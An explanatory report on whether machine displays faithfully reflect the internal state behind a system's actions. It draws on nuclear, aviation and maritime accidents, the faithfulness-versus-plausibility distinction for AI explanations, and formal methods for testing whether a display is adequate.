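# Whether displays of an AI system's internal state show what drives its actions

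## What a display of machine state claims, and what faithful means

Machines that act partly on their own usually show people something about what they are doing. An aircraft's panel names the autopilot's current setting, a self-driving car draws the surrounding street on a screen, and a chatbot prints reasons for its answer. A display, in this report, is anything a system shows a user as an account of its own state. An operator is anyone who supervises or relies on the machine, such as a driver, pilot, controller or chatbot user. Operators use displays to decide when to step in. To support that decision, a display has to reflect the internal state that produces the machine's actions, but nothing guarantees that it does.

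### The light at Three Mile Island

The problem is older than AI. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed to let the pressure off. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of what it could hold. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they left it open because a light in the control room had led them to think the relief valve was shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent to the valve. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications.

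The light correctly showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. This was a commanded state, meaning what the control system had signaled the valve to do. The operators needed a measured state, which a sensor detects from the valve itself.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called on all plants to indicate the position of these valves in the control room, based on measurement of either the valve's position or the flow through it. The request was an item in *Task II.D: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. In 1980 the Electric Power Research Institute studied a way to sense the flow, using sensors much like microphones fixed to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six types of valve under simulated plant conditions. An open valve was 100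 to 1,000 times louder than a shut one, depending on the type. The sensor measures noise, so somebody still has to infer the valve's position from it, but the difference in loudness is large enough to make that inference safe.

Other facts about a reactor, such as whether enough water is cooling the core, are much harder to sense, so a display of them has to show a state that the system infers from several readings. The NRC wanted an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" of inadequate cooling and let plants derive it from existing measurements, for instance by using temperatures to estimate how much of the core was uncovered. The NRC counted an indication as unambiguous only if it appeared whichever physical process had caused the poor cooling and was not set off by unrelated phenomena.

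Nearly everything that a self-driving car shows about its surroundings is inferred in this sense. Its cameras measure brightness and its radar detects echoes, so the car's software has to infer from these readings that an object is a pedestrian.

### Four things that can disagree

At Three Mile Island, a valve was open, although the control system had commanded it to shut. The indicator light matched the command, and the operators believed the valve was shut. Whenever a person monitors a machine, the same four things are involved: the world, the control state, the display and the operator's belief. The control state is the set of internal values from which the system computes its next action. In a car, it includes the values that determine whether the car brakes or keeps driving.

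Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian may or may not be standing. Each of the four items can have the pedestrian present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations, but six are enough here. The operator's belief, in this example, is about whether the car has registered a pedestrian.

| World | Control state | Display | Operator's belief about the car | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
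| present | present | present | present | Nothing |
| present | absent | absent | absent | Accuracy error: the display is faithful, but both it and the car are wrong about the road |
| present | absent | present | present | Unfaithfulness: the display is right about the road, but the car will not brake |
| present | present | absent | absent | Unfaithfulness and an accuracy error: the car brakes for someone the screen does not show |
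| absent | present | absent | absent | Unfaithfulness: the display is right about the road, but the car brakes for nobody |
| present | present | present | absent | Misreading: the operator overlooks or misunderstands a correct display |

A display is inaccurate when it doesn't match the world, unfaithful when it doesn't match the machine's control state, and misread when the operator takes it to mean something other than what it shows. The best-studied problem related to misreading is mode confusion, in which an operator has a false belief about which of a machine's settings is active or what the machine will do in that setting.

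When the car has missed a real pedestrian, a faithful screen that leaves the pedestrian out is more useful to an operator who is also looking through the windscreen than an unfaithful one that correctly shows the pedestrian, though intuition tends to suggest the opposite. The operator sees a person on the road and an empty crossing on the faithful screen, and that mismatch is a warning that the car is about to drive on. With the accurate but unfaithful screen, the operator sees the pedestrian in both places and has no reason to brake.

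The valve light fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It was faithful, since it followed what the control system had done, but the operators read it as showing the state of the valve, and for that it was inaccurate. Whether the light or its readers were to blame depends on what a reasonable person would take such a light to mean, and someone watching for a leak will assume it shows the state of the valve. A designer has to decide what a display reports before anyone can judge whether it is correct.

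### Accurate, faithful and plausible

A display is accurate if it matches the world, whatever the control state is. It is faithful if it reflects the control state, so a faithful display can still be wrong about the world. A display is plausible if it convinces people, which it can do without being faithful, and a faithful display may not be plausible. The usual source for the distinction between plausible and faithful is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language software that defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

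Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an added component that writes an explanation of each decision. The developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to write similar ones. Nothing in that training makes the text match how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge believes is the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

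People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. Asking users which explanation they prefer therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether users make better decisions with the explanation in front of them. They give an invented case in which a system highlights words in a text to show what its answer rests on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task, even though the highlighting always misrepresents what the model relied on. Such a display might be enough for an operator who only wants to know when to step in, but not for one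 who wants to know why the machine acted in order to predict what it will do next.

Accident investigators have an even clearer need for faithfulness. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Molly problem", from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. An empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses. Investigators want to find out whether the car had registered her. An accurate reconstruction of the street wouldn't tell them, because it would show only that Molly was there, which they already know.

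Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge a weakness in their definition, which is that nobody has said exactly what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. Replacing "reasoning process" with "control state" sets aside whether a machine reasons and narrows the question to which internal values affect the action and whether the display follows those values.

### Where the control state sits in a learned system

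The control state is harder to find in a neural network than in the valve circuit, where anyone with a wiring diagram could point to it. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs are good enough, so engineers do not choose them by hand. For each camera image, the layers produce a great many unlabeled intermediate numbers, which are the network's internal activity.

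The encoder is the part of a network that turns raw sensor data into intermediate numbers, called features, for later parts to use. To find out what the features contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads one fact from them, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead. A successful probe shows that the features contain the fact, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of a broken wrist, even though the age has nothing to do with how the wrist broke.

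How hard the search is depends on how the system is built. Omeiza and colleagues divide a self-driving car's work into perception, localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control. In a modular system, separate parts do these jobs and pass readable data between them. The perception part may pass the planner a list of objects with their positions, and a screen can draw that same list, though some of the objects shown may have had no effect on the plan. An end-to-end system is one trained network that turns sensor data into actions. It need not produce readable data in between, so there may be no list to draw. If such a car shows its passengers a street scene, as a Tesla does, whether the scene can be faithful depends on how engineers produced it.

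### Why agreement is weak evidence, and what an intervention adds

Counting how often a display matches the machine is a weak test of whether the display is faithful, because the two can agree most of the time without being connected. Suppose one network drives a car and a second, unconnected network draws the screen. Each detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians, and their misses are unrelated. Over 10,000 pedestrians, both detect 9,801 and both miss one, so the screen matches the driving network 98 per cent of the time. Yet the driving network misses 100 pedestrians, and the screen shows 99 of them. Real networks that share a camera would probably miss many of the same pedestrians, which would make the screen less misleading and raise the agreement further without connecting the screen to the driving.

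The valve light had the same weakness. It was right whenever the valve obeyed its signal. Under NRC inspection guidance from 1986, someone has to observe valves with remote indicators at least every two years to verify the indicators. The guidance also reports that, after a search of plants' incident records, NRC staff concluded that wrong indications were too rare to justify having operators rely only on readings taken at the valve. Both the check and the conclusion are sensible, but an inspector who watched the Three Mile Island valve open and close normally would have passed the light.

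An intervention, a deliberate change to one thing to see what else changes, would have shown that the light depended on the signal sent to the valve rather than on the valve's position. If someone had held the valve open and sent the signal to close, the light would still have indicated that the valve was closed.

Editing the pedestrian out of the camera image is easy, but it proves little about whether a car's display is faithful, because the two unconnected networks above both use the camera and would both respond. A better test changes a value that the car's planner uses. In a modular system, the tester can delete the pedestrian from the object list before the list reaches the planner. If the car stops braking and the pedestrian also vanishes from the screen, the display and the planner plausibly draw on the same value. If the car stops braking but the pedestrian stays on the screen, the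 display is unfaithful. If the pedestrian vanishes but the car still brakes, the screen follows the list, but something else is causing the braking, perhaps a separate emergency system.

Researchers on language models have long used a simpler version of this test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it marks as important should change the model's decision, and deleting the words it marks as unimportant should not. Later researchers turned these two checks into scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the decision shifts when the important words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how far those words alone produce the decision.

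Erasure can also lead a tester to reject a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption the two do not endorse. Suppose a car's camera and radar both detect a pedestrian, and its display correctly reports the camera's detection. If a tester blanks out the camera, the car still brakes because of the radar. A tester who expected the car not to brake would wrongly conclude that the camera had played no part.

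A single clear failure under intervention shows that a display is not always faithful, but proving that it always is would require testing an enormous number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail that standard somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, by model and task or by region of the input. For a car's screen, researchers might report how many of the interventions made in daylight at marked crossings left the display matching the planner's value. They would need a separate figure for the same car at night in rain.

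## How operators lose track of what an automated system is doing

A display can show the control state accurately and still fail, because the person reading it may misread or overlook it. The best evidence on these failures comes from aircraft and ship accidents, because investigators can often reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what the machine was doing, what its instruments showed and how the crew responded.

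Many of these accidents involve modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. When Caps Lock is on, for example, a keyboard's letter keys type capitals instead of small letters. Someone who forgets about Caps Lock sees the wrong letter at once and deletes it. An autopilot has far more modes and can change some of them without a command from the pilot. The pilot may not notice the effects of a wrong mode until it is too late to correct them.

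### From a mode change to a surprise

In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues work through an example in a flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along a programmed path. They based the example on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner but made up much of the detail, so it doesn't describe a real aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft is descending along a preset path towards an altitude where a speed limit begins. If it flies more than five knots faster than its target speed, the pilot is meant to extend the speed brakes, which add drag. If the speed keeps rising anyway and is over the limit when the aircraft is 750 feet above that altitude, the system automatically switches to a mode called Descent Path Overspeed. It levels the aircraft off, waits until the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit, then resumes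 the descent.

The pilot has not asked for any of this. A message about the speed limit appears on the unit that pilots use to program the computer, but nothing changes on the flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations on the main flight display that names the active modes. A pilot who relies on the annunciator believes that the aircraft is still in its ordinary descent and expects it to keep descending. When it levels off instead, the pilot experiences what researchers call an automation surprise. The pilot's belief was false before the surprise, and it could have lasted much longer if the aircraft had done nothing visibly odd.

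Rodriguez and colleagues use a list of six design features that can cause mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes that the operator did not command, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The level-off combines an uncommanded change with missing feedback. The same imaginary system is also inconsistent. The pilot has to act when the message "ADD DRAG" appears, but can leave "REDUCE DRAG" alone because the system will add engine power by itself if the speed falls ten knots below the target. A pilot who learns how to respond to one message and treats the other the same way will get it wrong.

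Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the aircraft stops descending and when it starts again. The mode would still change without a command, but the pilot would be more likely to notice. The researchers found these problems by comparing a model of the pilot's task with a model of the system's behaviour. Others have tried to find such problems with formal methods.

Automation also makes operators more dependent on displays. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, give the example of a driver steering by hand, who keeps the car in its lane using both the view of the road and the forces felt through the steering wheel. A system that steers for the driver may leave the view but remove the forces. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on, so they could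 no longer tell what was happening in the plant unless the new displays showed it.

### Strasbourg, 1992: one window for two kinds of number

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. It began its final descent at the correct distance from the airport but descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. Within a minute it hit a mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

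An A320 pilot could set the autopilot's descent as a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode) or as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). The same knob set both values, and the same window showed them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window left off the last two zeros. The captain had worked out a slope of 3.3 degrees for this approach and said so in his briefing.

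Letters in the window identified the mode, but the digits were three times as large. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), a pilot could read the letters only from directly in front. The button that changed the mode was some way from the knob that set the number, while an identical button right beside the knob switched an altitude reading to metres. The manufacturer intended pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected slope or rate.

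The Commission of Investigation could not establish the reason for the rapid descent with any certainty, but it rated two explanations as "quite probable". In one, the pilots believed the autopilot was in angle mode because they had forgotten to change the mode or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, the captain knew it was in vertical speed mode but entered 33 from memory, without thinking about the units. Flight data showed that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, which is consistent with both explanations. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) does not rule out a fault in the control panel, but calls it "very improbable". The FAA's account describes the pilots' selection error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

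Under either of the more likely explanations, the window accurately showed the 33 that the autopilot was flying, but the number was ambiguous. Eight months after the crash, however, an A320 control panel was found to have a fault that could send the autopilot a different number from the one in its window. If that had happened at Strasbourg, the display would have been wrong.

The Commission had reasons to think this unlikely. It knew of only one such panel in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying. But incident reports suggested that pilots confused the two modes and failed to notice for some time about once in every 100,000 hours, which would be about 14 cases in the same 1.4 million hours.

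The crew had other chances to discover the error. About 40 seconds before impact, the flight met the conditions for the vertical speed indicator to turn amber. The captain evidently looked at the same screen 28 seconds before impact, because he extended the airbrakes to deal with the rising airspeed, but he did not look into why it was rising. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway, and the recordings suggest that they had almost stopped checking the descent.

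The flight director is a pair of crossed bars that show whether the aircraft is following its selected path. Pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well. At Strasbourg the bars were centred because the autopilot was carrying out its command exactly, but the command was a mistake. A display of this kind shows only how closely a machine follows its instructions, so it cannot reveal that an instruction is wrong.

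The Commission could not show that the cockpit layout alone had caused the error. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60, the two hardly spoke, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of approaching ground. Still, the Commission expected that other crews would sometimes check each other just as poorly, however good their training. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it therefore asked for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected value to appear on the main flight display. The window now shows a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

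### The Royal Majesty, 1995: a map with the wrong source

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next night it ran aground off Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without correcting for wind and current. The wind and current pushed the ship slowly west-southwest for more than 34 hours.

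The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It then showed the abbreviations "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. Both were in small characters on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main control position. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant and had seen them before, but all testified that they did not see them on this voyage.

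A map on the main console showed the ship on its planned track. The map did not change when the receiver changed mode, because the two manufacturers had different ways of signalling that GPS data was unavailable. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to keep labelling its messages as GPS data but mark them as invalid. The autopilot's designers at STN Atlas expected a receiver without a signal to send blank positions or stop sending, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated positions as if they had come from satellites.

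The receiver's display was correct, but the crew did not notice it. The map showed the ship in the wrong place, yet it accurately reflected the autopilot's control state, because the autopilot was steering by the same wrong position. Even an added label naming the autopilot's position source would have read "GPS". Making the map more faithful to the autopilot would not have saved the ship, because the crew needed to compare the position with something outside the system.

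The ship's position alarm did not provide an independent check on the GPS receiver. It was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position calculated by the autopilot. But the autopilot was using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings as the receiver, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly while both drifted away from the true one. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the autopilot did not make proper use of it as a check, and neither did the officers for most of the voyage.

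When a display accurately shows a system's mistaken estimate, the view outside can alert the operator to the error, but operators can miss the warning, as they did on the Royal Majesty. The NTSB described the ship's officers as "sailing the map display". The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at about the expected time and place and assumed it marked the entrance to the shipping lane, but it probably marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights that would not normally be visible from the shipping lane, or when they later reported blue and white water straight ahead.

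A mismatch between the screen and the view out the window helps operators only if they are prepared to believe what they see outside. Lee and Seppelt point out that the map combined its data into a simple picture without showing how good the data were. This made the map easy to follow on an ordinary day but of very little help to the officers when the GPS failed.

### Asiana 214, 2013: a throttle that had stopped controlling speed

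On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana approached San Francisco too low and too slow and struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The crew could see the runway, and the aircraft had an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power and can keep the aircraft at a chosen speed.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the autothrottle stopped controlling the aircraft's speed. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, according to AIN's aviation trade-press article *Asiana 214*. The aircraft was lower than that, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.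 This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noted the change. At about 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft had slowed to the correct speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and it kept slowing. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away.

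The mode display correctly showed that HOLD was active, but this went unnoticed. Noticing it might not have been enough. HOLD means that the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where they are, but a tired pilot who expects the system to control the speed could easily think it means that the speed is being held.

The mode was also hard to understand because switches for other equipment could affect it. Under Asiana's procedures for a visual approach, the crew had to switch off both flight directors at the same time. According to AIN, doing so would have reset the autothrottle and cleared the impending HOLD. Switching off the flight directors, which are a steering aid, could therefore affect whether the autothrottle controlled the speed, and a pilot could hardly be expected to work that out during the last minutes of an approach.

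The NTSB's probable causes included the crew's poor management of the descent, their inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. Its contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described adequately. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain the proper speed even after the pilot put it into HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). This is a good, though limited, argument about the machine's behaviour. Missing a mode's label is less dangerous if the mode does what pilots already expect.

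### Why pilots miss a mode that is on display

Investigators study only the flights that went wrong, so accident reports can't be used to estimate how often crews miss a mode change. Researchers have used simulators to observe what pilots do on more ordinary flights. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods built a simulated flight around situations that earlier surveys and observations had found troublesome, to test whether airline pilots understood the flight management system and could keep track of what it was doing. The pilots could operate it in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge and mode awareness that could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

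Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator (*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, 2007). The pilots watched basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode indications. They often failed to check the modes they had selected, and they often missed changes that the automation made. Sometimes they looked at a mode label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

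Operators who look at a display too little need a different remedy from those who misunderstand it. A more conspicuous label may catch the eye of a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but it will not help one who reads "HOLD" and draws the wrong conclusion.

Pilots often miss mode changes even when the display highlights them. Boeing's airliners briefly draw a green box around a mode label after it changes, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes. The A320 had a similar box that stayed on for ten seconds, and the Strasbourg inquiry examined why it might fail. A pilot can read the label only when looking within about two degrees of it. Further out, the pilot may notice the box appear or disappear but cannot tell which mode the label names. A pilot absorbed in the navigation screen may not notice the box at all.

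The box is even less use when a mode fails to change. Suppose the A320's captain pressed the button for metres, thinking it was the mode button. No new mode would have appeared, so there would have been nothing to highlight. To catch the mistake, he would have had to notice that the change he expected hadn't appeared. The Commission of Investigation thought that noticing this depends on pilots' habit of checking each successful change. Pilots who rarely make that check are unlikely to notice when a change fails to appear.

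Loud alarms can weaken the habit further. On the Royal Majesty, earlier GPS trouble had usually set off the autopilot's position alarm, so the officers had come to treat silence as proof that the GPS was working. They did not know that the alarm did not catch every GPS failure. The NTSB compared this to what the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which people rely on a backup warning and stop checking the main indication.

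After an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the FAA (1996) examined how crews dealt with cockpit automation. It found difficulties across aircraft types, manufacturers, operators and regions, which makes it hard to blame them on a few badly trained crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes earlier remedies as mainly policies, procedures and training. Training can help, because pilots who know what HOLD does have a better chance of using the information.

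### Modes that nobody has named

In all three accidents, investigators could name the mode that the operators had lost track of or might have mistaken: vertical speed, dead reckoning and HOLD. Designers had built each mode into the machine and labeled it, so an investigator could look up what it did and compare that with what the crew expected. The A320's ambiguous window could be fixed by adding two zeros, and everyone could agree on what they meant.

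Cars that steer and brake for their drivers also have designed modes. For instance, lane keeping may be on or off, and a driver can be wrong about which. Much of the aviation evidence should apply to such cases. If a car turns off lane keeping and shows this only by changing the colour of a small icon, some drivers will very likely miss it.

A trained network's behavior can change while the system stays on. Suppose a network was trained on few examples of pedestrians in heavy rain and brakes later for them than it does in dry weather. This would look like a change of mode to a passenger, but no designer created a "rain mode", and no line of code marks where it starts. The network's internal activity may differ between the two conditions in thousands of numbers, and the difference may be gradual. The car therefore has no label to display, and its manual has no entry explaining what the car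 will do.

Designers of conventional automation also keep some modes off the display. The flight system that Rodriguez and colleagues studied had control modes that were never indicated to the pilot, and the researchers accepted that pilots should not have to know about every mode. But the system's designers had a list of modes to choose from. For a trained network, someone first has to find the internal states that matter and name them. They then have to change those states and watch what the car does, to show that the names predict its actions.

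## How to prove that a display tells the operator enough

Every display leaves things out. An autopilot has more internal states than a panel could show or a pilot could follow, so its designers let one light or label stand for several of them. This makes the display a many-to-one map from the machine's states to what the pilot sees. Such a display can be accurate in everything it shows and still fail the operator, because two states that look the same on the panel may respond differently to the same button.

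If designers have a complete list of a machine's states, they can calculate whether this will happen. Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel worked out a method in the late 1990s. In *Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann, Moodi and colleagues (1998) ask whether a display lets the operator tell for certain what configuration the machine is in, and whether it lets the operator predict what configuration the machine will enter after a particular button press or change of setting.

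### What counts as enough

*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) analyzes four things: the machine, the task, the operator's model and the display. It describes the machine as a list of states and the transitions between them, some triggered by the operator and some automatic. The task sorts these states into groups that the operator has to tell apart. For instance, a pilot may need to know whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude, but not which equation the autopilot is using to get there. The operator's model is what the operator has learned from manuals and training, written in the same form as the machine but usually with fewer states. The display shows some of the machine's transitions, and the operator uses them to update the model as the machine changes state.

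A display is adequate for a task if an operator who understands the machine can always tell which group of states it is in and which group it will enter next. Adequacy therefore depends on the task. Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* describes a machine that always ends in the same state but can get there by two routes, depending on a hidden condition. An operator who only has to reach the final state does not need to know the condition. But if one route deployed an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight, as the paper suggests it might, the pilot would need to see the condition displayed before pressing the button. The pilot would also need to know what the condition does, or displaying it would not help.

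### A cruise control with an ambiguous light

Suppose a car's cruise control has five states. In Empty, it is on but has no stored speed. In Cruising, it holds a stored speed, and in Following, it slows down to stay behind another car. Braking puts it into Paused, which keeps the stored speed. If the car's camera detects a new speed-limit sign during a pause, the system deletes the stored speed because that speed may no longer be legal.

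| State | Light | Set button | Resume button | Brake pedal | Power button | Automatic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | none | Off | Off | Off | Empty | none |
| Empty | white | Cruising | Empty | Empty | Off | none |
| Cruising | green | Cruising | Cruising | Paused | Off | Following, behind a slower car |
| Following | green | Following | Following | Paused | Off | Cruising, when the road clears |
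| Paused | white | Cruising | Cruising | Paused | Off | Empty, when the camera reads a new sign |

The driver's task is to know whether the car is controlling its own speed and whether the next use of a button or pedal will change that. This task puts Cruising and Following in one group and the other three states in another.

The test runs the machine and the driver's model side by side. It starts with both switched off and tries every event that the machine allows. If the driver can observe an event, both move to their next state. If not, only the machine moves. The test records each new pair of states and continues from there until no new pairs turn up. It then looks for three kinds of fault:

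- The machine is in one task group and the driver's model is in another.
- The machine can make a visible change that the driver's model does not include.
- The driver's model includes a command that the machine will not carry out in its present state.

Suppose the driver has learned that a white light means "ready" and that Resume turns it green. The test finds a fault after two events. Pressing Power puts the system into Empty and turns on the white light. Pressing Resume then does nothing, although the driver expects the car to start controlling its speed.

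Better training seems the obvious remedy. The manual could explain that Resume works only when a speed is stored, which is the case after braking but not when the system has just been switched on. A driver who knows this can tell Empty from Paused by remembering what has happened since the system came on. With this improved model, the test finds a longer failing sequence:

| Event | Machine | Light | Driver's belief |
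|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses Power | Empty | white | Empty |
| Driver presses Set | Cruising | green | Cruising |
| Driver brakes | Paused | white | Paused |
| Camera reads a new sign | Empty | white | Paused |
| Driver presses Resume | Empty | white | expected Cruising |

The driver has done nothing wrong. If the camera had missed the sign, the driver would have pressed the same buttons and seen the same lights, and Resume would have worked. Even a driver who saw the sign cannot know whether the camera read it. More training cannot fix this, because the driver has the same evidence in both cases. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a driver who assumes that the stored speed is gone may brush against Resume and make the car accelerate to the old limit.

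### Finding the smallest repair

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, give a rule for when a display can safely show two states the same way. Both states must belong to the same task group, and any sequence of events possible from both must end in the same task group whichever state it starts from.

There are too many sequences to check one by one, but a program can get the same answer by checking pairs of states. It first marks every pair whose states belong to different task groups. It then marks any pair that a single event turns into an already marked pair, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The display can show the same picture for both states in an unmarked pair.

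The cruise control has ten pairs of states. Six of them combine a state in which the car controls its speed with one in which it does not, so the program marks those immediately. Off and Empty are in the same group, but pressing Set in Off changes nothing, while pressing it in Empty switches the car to Cruising, so the program marks that pair too. It marks Off and Paused for the same reason, and Empty and Paused because Resume affects them differently. Only Cruising and Following remain unmarked, since every button and pedal has an equivalent effect in both.

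The smallest adequate display therefore has four pictures, one more than the present design. The designer could show the stored speed, when there is one, beside the white light. If no number appears there, the driver knows that Resume will do nothing. A picture separating Cruising from Following would not help with this task, though a designer relying on intuition might have added one. It would be necessary if the driver also had to know whether the car had registered a vehicle ahead.

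Intuition about whether a display is adequate can fail even for a small machine. Heymann and Degani describe a vehicle transmission with eight internal states in three speeds: low, medium and high. Pushing the lever up from low usually selects medium, but from one of the three low states it selects high, so a display that shows only the speed is clearly inadequate. They then try a display that splits low in two. This also fails, because after one automatic shift within low, the operator pushes the lever expecting high and gets medium. The calculation gives a display with five indications, including a separate one for each low state.

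There can be more than one smallest display. In a more abstract example, Heymann and Degani's procedure reduces nine states to five, and one of the original states could be grouped under either of two displayed states. They also admit that the results are not necessarily intuitive. A designer still has to choose one of the correct displays and draw it in a way people can understand.

### An autopilot that ignored the new altitude

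The same kind of ambiguity existed in a real airliner. Degani and Heymann describe an autopilot climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. On the way up, it switches by itself to a mode called Capture, which gradually levels the aircraft off. Suppose it switches at 7,000 feet. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to go back down, and a pilot enters the new altitude. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If it is 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely.

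The difference depends on the altitude at which Capture began. The autopilot will return to an altitude above that point but not to one below it. The point varies with the aircraft's climb rate, and the display doesn't show it in advance or keep it afterwards. To find it, a pilot would have to read the altimeter at the moment the mode changed.

One crew reported entering an altitude below that point. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

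Degani and colleagues built their model of the machine from extensive simulator sessions and their model of the pilot from the manufacturer's training manuals. When they ran the two models together, they found that turning the altitude knob while the autopilot was in Capture could lead to either of two states, and the pilot had no way to tell which. The manuals also wrongly implied that the aircraft would fail to level off at any newly set altitude it had already passed. In the example, the aircraft does level off at 8,000 feet after passing it.

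Correcting the manuals would have given pilots the right rule, but they would still have lacked the altitude at which Capture began, which they needed to apply it. Degani and Heymann therefore conclude that only a change to the display or the autopilot would solve the problem. The display could show that altitude, though the pilot would then have to work out what it meant. Showing whether the aircraft was going to level off would be easier for the pilot. The word "Capture" on the panel was accurate, but it covered two situations that pilots needed to tell apart.

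### Rushby's search of the MD-88 autopilot

Checking pairs of states by hand soon becomes impractical. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can reach and tests whether a rule always holds. If the rule fails, the program prints the events that led to the failure. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this technique to an altitude problem in the MD-88 airliner.

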